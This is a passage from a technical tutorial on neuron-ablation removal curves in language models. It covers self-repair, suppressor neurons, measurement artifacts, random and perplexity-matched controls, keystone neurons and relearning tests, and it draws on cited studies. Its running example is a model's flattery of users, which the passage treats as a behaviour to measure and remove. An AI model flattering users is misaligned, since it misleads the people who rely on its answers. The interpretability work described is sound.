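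The evidence is still narrow, since most of it concerns one-word verdicts. On a second task, in which GPT-2 Small names the person who receives something, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could affect fit the law, all of them counterweights. It is still unknown whether the law applies to habits that develop over a whole answer.

Ahmad and colleagues' results also don't rule out rescaling when a researcher zeroes neurons. In three prominent counterweights, the final rescaling step accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution. But they moved activations towards their opposite values instead of deleting them, and moving activations this way needn't shorten the final vector. They say their check doesn't carry over to deletion. Their results make a single mechanism more plausible than Rushing and Nanda thought, at least for part of self-repair, but a removal curve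 may still include both effects.

### Rises caused by the measurement

Chance alone can make the behaviour seem to return. Suppose the true flattery rate is 20% at ten successive values of k, the number of muted neurons, and a researcher measures each on 30 new answers. The lowest of the ten results will on average be just under 10%. The points after it will mostly be higher, so the curve will seem to dip and recover even though the true rate is constant.

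Using the same prompts at every k lets the researcher count the answers that changed. If the model resumes flattery on three prompts and stops on none, a split at least that one-sided would happen by chance 25% of the time. If it resumes on six and stops on none, the figure is 3%. Even that is weak evidence if the researcher picked the most striking of many steps on the curve.

The behaviour may also seem to return because muting has broken the model. If a judge counts every answer as flattery unless it corrects the user, meaningless text will count as flattery. The measured rate can then fall as the behaviour disappears and rise again as the answers become incoherent. Similarly, in a forced choice, a model that picks "Yes" or "No" at random will agree with the user half the time, so damage can raise the flattery rate from 0% to 50% without restoring anything the model learned.

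A saturated score, one stuck at its minimum or maximum, can make a gradual recovery or decline look sudden. If a researcher mutes three suppressors one at a time and the margin on a prompt rises from −3 to −2, −1 and finally +0.2, the yes-or-no score changes only at the last step, so the third neuron seems to have caused the whole rebound.

### A literary style curve that ends above its baseline

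Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, reports one of the more striking rising curves. The study compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on an imitation written by GPT-4. It then zeroed increasing numbers of neurons in layer 21 that distinguished the two texts, and scored the style of what GPT-2 wrote. The scores between the first and last rows follow from the reported percentage changes:

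| Neurons muted | Change from baseline | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.793 |
| 1 | −13.4% | 0.687 |
| 2 | almost none | 0.793 |
| 5 | −8.0% | 0.730 |
| 10 | +10.8% | 0.879 |
| 20 | +14.0% | 0.904 |
| 50 | +25.7% | 0.997 |

Enkhbayar suggests that neurons active on literary text may interfere with writing it. That could be true, but the style score combines only the use of short words, sentence length and the number of commas, so a damaged model that wrote "and he, and so he, and then he" could score very well. Enkhbayar concedes that the simple score may explain some of the paradoxical results.

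The evaluation also used a tiny sample of three prompts with 250 tokens of randomly sampled text each, or about ten ordinary sentences per prompt. A few long sentences could move the average considerably. Muting neurons in several layers gave different results. The score fell by 11.4% with two layers, 1.8% with three and 20.7% with four.

It is also unclear which neurons the study muted. The largest difference between the two kinds of writing is 1.4 standard deviations in the text but 3.12 in a table. The neuron that did the most damage when muted alone is described as one of the ten that best distinguished the texts, yet it is missing from the printed list of the top 20. The study used only one layer and one crude style score, so the curve can't show whether the behaviour came back because of suppressors, changed roles or damaged text. A good first step would be to mute 50 random neurons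 in the same layer, using many samples per prompt and human readers.

### Finding the cause of a rise

The suspects are the neurons that the researcher muted between the low point and the rise. Suppose S is the set already muted at the low point, and i is one suspect. Two comparisons separate a fixed suppressor from a neuron that has changed its role:

effect alone = B({i}) − B(∅)

effect in context = B(S ∪ {i}) − B(S)

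B(∅) is the untouched model's score. For the −1.5 neuron in the Sydney example, the effect alone and the effect in context are both +1.5, whichever neurons are in S. For the relay that went from +0.4 to −0.5, they are −0.4 and +0.5 respectively. The difference between the two effects measures the interaction.

It also helps to restore the suspects one at a time while leaving everything else muted. If restoring a neuron lowers the score, that neuron is acting as a suppressor at that point on the curve, whatever it did in the untouched model. These tests and a few others give different results for different causes:

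| Test | Suppressor from the start | Changed role | Faulty measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute the suspect alone | score rises | score falls or hardly changes | varies |
| Restore only the suspect | score falls | score falls | varies |
| Re-rank after each removal, by signed effect | rise moves to the end of the list | rise disappears or comes later | rise may remain |
| Repeat the same order on new prompts | rise remains | rise usually remains | disappears if it was chance |
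| Change the replacement value | rise usually remains | size may change | may disappear if the value caused it |

No single row is decisive. If two suppressors duplicate each other, muting either one alone may do nothing, because the other still suppresses the behaviour. When both are muted, restoring either one may undo the whole rise. This combination of results looks like a changed role, so when the muting and restoring tests disagree, the researcher should also mute the suspected neurons in pairs.

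Greedy search with re-ranking can avoid a neuron that has become a suppressor, but it will eventually mute the suppressors too if it has to continue until the pool is empty. The researcher should let it stop when no remaining neuron would lower the score if muted.

Suppose the curve is low at k = 20 and high at k = 50, the next value tested. Muting each of the 30 added neurons alone and restoring each one in context takes 60 tests, or 18,000 runs with 300 prompts. Testing more values of k between 20 and 50 first usually takes fewer runs and may leave only a few neurons to check. The researcher can also look for likely counterweights by comparing the muted neuron's write vector with the input weights of later neurons. In Ahmad and colleagues' four models, closer alignment was associated with larger values of γ, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The sign of γ can't be determined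 from the alignment, so the comparison only suggests which neurons to test.

None of these tests will detect a judge that misclassifies incoherent text, because the same error can recur on new prompts. To find such errors, the researcher has to read some answers from both the low point and after the rise. Giving the judge a separate category for incoherent answers would also help.

### Whether to leave suppressors active

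Leaving suppressors out of the list lowers the removal count. Whether the lower count is more accurate depends on what it is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the fewest neurons a researcher must mute to stop the model agreeing that Sydney is the capital, the correct count is two.

Muting two neurons stops the model from agreeing, but more than two produce the behaviour. Two other supporting neurons are still active, and the rest of the model adds 0.5 to the margin. The model stops agreeing only because the suppressors outweigh these contributions. With all four supporting neurons muted, the margin is −1.6, the sum of 0.5 from the rest of the model and −2.1 from the suppressors.

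This means the smaller count may not be enough on every prompt. Suppose the −1.5 suppressor is inactive on a different prompt and everything else stays the same. Muting two supporting neurons then leaves a margin of 1.3, so the model agrees with the user. Muting all four leaves a margin of −0.1, so the model still narrowly disagrees. Muting more neurons after the first crossing can therefore be worthwhile, provided they are supporting neurons.

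The list of suppressors, like the ranking, has to come from prompts that are not in the test set. Otherwise some neurons will be left active only because they happened to lower the score on the test prompts, and the number of neurons that must be muted will look smaller than it would on new prompts.

Amplifying suppressors can also weaken a behaviour, without muting anything. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues lowered accuracy by 42.1% by zeroing good neurons and by 44.6% by doubling the activations of bad ones. A removal count leaves out amplification, so it can't measure how easy a behaviour is to remove when any method is allowed.

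The most informative approach is to report the count with suppressors active, and then the score after muting the suppressors too.

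## Checking that the behaviour is gone and the rest still works

Suppose a researcher mutes 20 neurons and a model's flattery rate falls from 60% to 5%. Those neurons may have produced the flattery, but the rate could also have fallen because muting any 20 neurons has the same effect, or because the model can no longer answer anything properly. The model may also still flatter users who word the question differently. Each of these possibilities needs its own check.

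### Random and matched controls

A control set is a set of other neurons that the researcher mutes in the same way and tests on the same prompts. If flattery falls just as far, the choice of neurons didn't matter. Different control sets rule out different explanations:

| Control set | Explanation it rules out, if flattery stays high | Explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equal number of random neurons from the whole model | muting any 20 neurons reduces flattery | the chosen neurons are in more sensitive layers |
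| Equal number of random neurons from each of the same layers | the layers explain the drop | the chosen neurons are more active than most |
| Neurons from the same layers with similar activation or write size | a change of that size explains the drop | the chosen neurons matter for text in general |
| As many neurons as it takes to do the same damage to general prediction | general damage explains the drop | damage that the measure of prediction misses |

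A neuron's write size is the average of abs(hᵢ) × ‖wᵢ‖, the length of what it adds to the residual stream. If muting sets the neuron to a value c instead of zero, the relevant size is abs(hᵢ − c) × ‖wᵢ‖. The researcher pairs each chosen neuron with the unchosen neuron in the same layer whose write size is closest. Suppose the chosen neurons have an average write size of 2.0 and a typical neuron has one of 0.05. Without matching, muting random neurons would change the residual stream about forty times less, so it would look harmless whatever the chosen neurons do. The most active neurons in a layer may have no close match, in which case this control is inconclusive.

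One random set isn't enough, because even if the choice of neurons made no difference, the chosen set would beat all of m random sets with probability 1/(m + 1). Lowering that probability to 5% takes at least 19 random sets, and lowering it to 1% takes at least 99.

### A control matched for damage

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) provide a good example of the last control in the table in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. In a gated model, a neuron's pre-activation is the input to its gate, gᵢ · x. For most neurons, pre-activations over a body of text roughly follow a bell curve. The researchers measured each neuron's departure from that curve by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance tend to give very different values to similar inputs, such as the vectors for "for" and "the".

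They took the 1% of neurons in each layer with the largest distance and set only their negative pre-activations to zero. This mutes a neuron on tokens where its gate is negative and leaves it unchanged on other tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intervention affects about 4,600 neurons.

One control did the same to a random 1% of the neurons in each layer, in ten draws. The other started with the neurons with the smallest distance and added more until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen as much as it had with the chosen neurons. That took 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

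The grammar test here, TSE, asks whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. The other row for each model is the average of eight tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, calculated from the published scores:

| Model and test | Untouched | Chosen 1% | Random 1% | Matched for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
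| Llama 3.1 8B, grammar | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B, grammar | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Mistral 7B, other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, grammar | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

The random control shows only that the chosen neurons matter more than most. It doesn't rule out that grammar is the first ability to decline when a model is damaged. The perplexity-matched control makes that unlikely for Llama and Mistral, because it harmed prediction as much as muting the chosen neurons did, but the grammar score rose slightly while the other scores fell by 8 to 11 points. Psychologists call it a double dissociation when two interventions each mainly damage a different ability. The pattern is much weaker in Qwen, where both interventions lowered the other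 test scores by about two points.

The result is also narrower than the near-chance TSE scores suggest. Llama's score on BLiMP, a grammar test that covers more kinds of construction, fell only from 81.2 to 77.5.

One weakness of the matched set as a control is that it contains the neurons with the smallest distances. The comparison shows that two extreme groups differ, but not how a typical set of neurons with the same effect on perplexity would behave. Enlarging several random sets until their effect on perplexity matched would have shown this.

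Kong and colleagues also checked whether the size of the change could explain the damage. They reversed the sign of the chosen neurons' outputs wherever the pre-activation was negative, which leaves the magnitude of those outputs unchanged. Doing this to the top 2% of neurons in Llama raised perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, whereas zeroing the same values only about doubled it. The sign must therefore carry information that later layers use. But reversing it also gives those layers false information, so the test measures the effect of adding a false signal as much as the effect of removing the true one.

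### When broad damage looks like removal

Muting the chosen neurons can wreck the whole model even when the random control comes out perfectly. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind seven tasks in seven models. Three tasks were sets of legal questions, and the others covered maths, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, they ranked neurons by activation times the gradient of the probability of the right answer, then zeroed the highest-ranked ones. They ranked the outputs of attention matrices along with MLP neurons, so their counts aren't comparable with counts of MLP neurons alone.

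In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing the 5,570 neurons (0.5%) ranked highest for LexGLUE, a set of questions about US law, lowered the score from 53.4% to 0%. Zeroing the same number of random neurons gave a score of 64.4%. But zeroing the top-ranked neurons also brought scores on nearly all the other tasks close to zero, so the drop on LexGLUE does not show that those neurons hold the model's legal reasoning.

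The damage depended heavily on how many neurons the researchers muted. Muting the top 1% reduced performance on every task to nearly zero, whichever task they had used to rank the neurons. Muting the top 0.3% affected only the task used for the ranking in some cases, such as physical common sense in both Qwen3 models and maths in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

General-purpose neurons explain much of this. In Llama, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons were in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B, only 316 of 5,529 were, yet muting almost any of the seven lists had ruined almost every task. In all seven models, when the researchers left the shared neurons active, muting the rest of a list damaged mainly the task used for the ranking.

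The scores can be misleading, though. PIQA, a test of physical common sense, offers two options, so guessing would score 50%, but the muted Llama scored 0%. Presumably it stopped writing answers that the scoring program could recognise. The controls have a similar problem. Zeroing random neurons raised Qwen3-8B's score on LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, from 14.2% to 43.6%. This is very unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge of Swiss law, and much more likely to have changed the format of its answers.

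A researcher can separate the two effects by reporting the share of valid answers and the accuracy among them. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options, as Kong and colleagues do with sentences, avoids the problem. The tests should also include abilities close to the target behaviour, because the neurons behind giving in to pushback in Qwen3.5-2B were also needed for correcting false claims.

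### Neurons that collapse the whole model

Some units do so much damage together that a few of them can ruin an otherwise reasonable list. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found such units in all 21 models they tested. They added random noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them in that order until perplexity was at least ten times as high. This took between 3 and 45 units. In Qwen2.5-72B, zeroing three raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. (The abstract seems to credit the 72B model with a rise of 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B.)

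The collapse comes only when the whole set is gone. For the four units in Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers tested every combination:

| Units zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 |

Most of these units are coordinates of an MLP block's output m, so each one collects contributions from every neuron in the block. Zeroing individual neurons had a smaller effect. When Qin and colleagues zeroed the ten highest-ranked outputs of the matrices that compute the neurons' activations, perplexity rose from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3B version. Muting a list of 200 neurons could still seriously damage a model if the list included ten like those in the 1B model, which made perplexity about four times higher.

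Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, found similar sets with a simpler method. They gave each model four prompts, one each on general knowledge, maths, programming and maths in another language. They kept the units that were among the most active in their matrix on all four prompts, and zeroed a growing share of them. The resulting sets, which they call keystone neurons, contain between 22 and 11,483 units, including attention units. Zeroing them lowered the scores on four benchmarks to 0 in all 19 models.

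In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, zeroing 90 selected units was enough to bring the scores on all four tests down to 0. Zeroing 90 random units from any single type of matrix left the score on MMLU, the exam-style test, at 70% to 72%, compared with 71% before. Zeroing the units with the largest weights lowered it to 68%. Bringing all four scores down to 0 with random units took about 144,000 of them. Replacing the 90 activations with their means instead of zeros also gave 0 on every test, so using means doesn't prevent the damage.

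Perplexity can almost miss a collapse of this kind. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 keystone neurons reduced all four scores to 0, but perplexity on ordinary web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. With 126 random units zeroed, it was 17.2. A researcher who used perplexity as the only check on side effects would see a moderate rise and might accept the result. The same limitation applies to perplexity-matched controls. (The random units weren't harmless either. They lowered the model's score on maths problems from 94% to 64%, which is another reason to test more than one random set.)

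Any ranked list could contain units like these, especially one ranked by activation size, and muting neurons one at a time won't reveal them. A ranking can also be stable and still contain them. Ji and colleagues identified these units with five separate groups of prompts, and the results overlapped by 74% to 97% on average, depending on the model. On a removal curve, the behaviour would persist until the last unit in the set was muted, then disappear along with everything else the model can do.

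To look for neurons that the model also needs for unrelated tasks, a researcher can record activations on several unrelated kinds of text and mark the neurons on the list that are among the most active in their layer on every kind. The researcher then mutes the marked neurons together and runs the unrelated tasks. If performance collapses, those neurons should stay active while the researcher redraws the curve. If the removal count then rises from 20 to 60, the original count measured how many neurons it took to break the model.

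### A re-test of hallucination neurons

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that a very small set of neurons both predicts and controls hallucination, where a model states false things as fact. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with stricter labels. They asked each question ten times and kept only those the model always or never got right. They then trained a sparse probe, a classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero, and selected the neurons with non-zero weights.

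The probes predicted hallucination well, but intervening on the neurons had only a small effect. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 questions, with every condition repeated for five random seeds:

| Model and questions | Neurons selected | Untouched | Muted | Activations doubled | Random neurons in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 9 | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
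| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 7 | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Muting these neurons made the answers slightly less accurate, and so did doubling their activations. If the neurons caused hallucination, muting them should have made the answers more accurate. The researchers selected neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones, so some may indicate a correct answer. Possibly, any disturbance to these neurons also slightly impairs the model in general. Cavus and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, because they didn't test other abilities.

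They conclude that the effect is larger than the random control's, but the evidence is weak. Their significance tests compare the muted model with the untouched one, not with the control. In Gemma, the difference from the control is one percentage point. In MedGemma it is 2.7 points, but two thirds of that comes from an unexplained improvement in the control.

The selected neurons also have many near-duplicates. Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. When the researchers trained a probe that spreads its weight over correlated neurons, its top neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection. Muting nine neurons may therefore do little because similar neurons remain active. The researchers suggest drawing control neurons from these correlated groups to show whether the selected neurons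 have any special role, but they haven't run that test yet.

### Not displayed or no longer stored

A model can stop showing a behaviour on the test prompts and still have nearly everything it needs to produce it. Muting neurons at run time doesn't erase anything, so the behaviour returns when the researcher unmutes them. The more interesting question is whether the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without them.

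The easiest test is to try new wordings of the prompts. The average over wordings can hide a failure, because a flattery rate of 2% across 20 wordings could mean 40% on one and zero on the others. The rate for the worst wording is therefore also worth reporting, after confirming it on new questions, since the highest of 20 rates is partly due to chance. Testing on new subjects matters too, because the neurons selected can differ between subjects. In Gemma, the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected using trivia questions and those they selected using biomedical questions had four in common. The sets selected using biomedical questions and ordinary web queries had none in common, even though all three kinds of question test factual recall.

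Muting is more likely to carry over to other languages with some neuron rankings than with others. If neurons are ranked by their direct effect on "Yes" and "No", the top ones may have little influence on an answer in French, because "Oui" and "Non" have different rows in the model's final matrix. But neurons that represent the user's mistake at an earlier stage might affect answers in any language. Onami and colleagues found some sign of this in three models, using three sets of legal questions, one in Chinese, one in English, and one in a mixture of English and German. Muting the neurons for one set tended to lower scores on the other two. The tendency was weak, and it could reflect shared reasoning or a shared multiple-choice format.

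Longer conversations add a different problem, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input. A useful test is to let the unmodified model flatter the user twice, then mute the neurons for the third answer. If the flattery continues, attention heads may be copying the pattern from the earlier answers, which a test on single questions would not reveal.

Brief retraining tests what is left of the behaviour more directly. The researcher trains the muted model on a few examples of the behaviour and records how quickly it returns. A quick return alone is little evidence, because models can also learn new behaviours quickly, so the best comparison is the model from before fine-tuning, trained on the same examples. If that model needs 400 examples to reach a flattery rate of 30% and the muted model needs only 20, most of what the behaviour depends on has probably survived the muting.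 If the muted model also needs about 400, muting has removed most of the advantage that fine-tuning gave it. A behaviour learned in pretraining has no such comparison model, so the result is harder to interpret.

The result of further training depends on how the researcher mutes the neurons. If the write vector wᵢ is set to zero in the weights, the activation hᵢ remains, so training can rebuild wᵢ. This tests how easily someone could undo the edit. To test whether other neurons can take over, the researcher has to keep hᵢ at zero throughout training. In a gated model, setting both wᵢ and uᵢ to zero has the same effect, because the gradient for each is then zero and ordinary training leaves both unchanged.

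Quick relearning undermines the claim that the model no longer has the behaviour, but not the claim that the muted neurons normally produce it.

### What a credible curve reports

Besides the ranking, the candidate pool and the replacement values, a reader needs:

- the first and lasting crossings, with error bars, on prompts that played no part in choosing the neurons;
- the same curve for at least 19 random sets from the same layers, and for sets matched for write size and for perplexity;
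- scores on unrelated and closely related tasks at each k, with the share of valid answers given separately;
- the count with general-purpose and keystone neurons left active;
- a few complete answers from the point where the behaviour is supposed to be gone;
- results for new wordings, other languages and longer conversations, including the worst case;
- for any claim of permanent removal, the number of training examples that brings the behaviour back, next to the number for a model that never had it.
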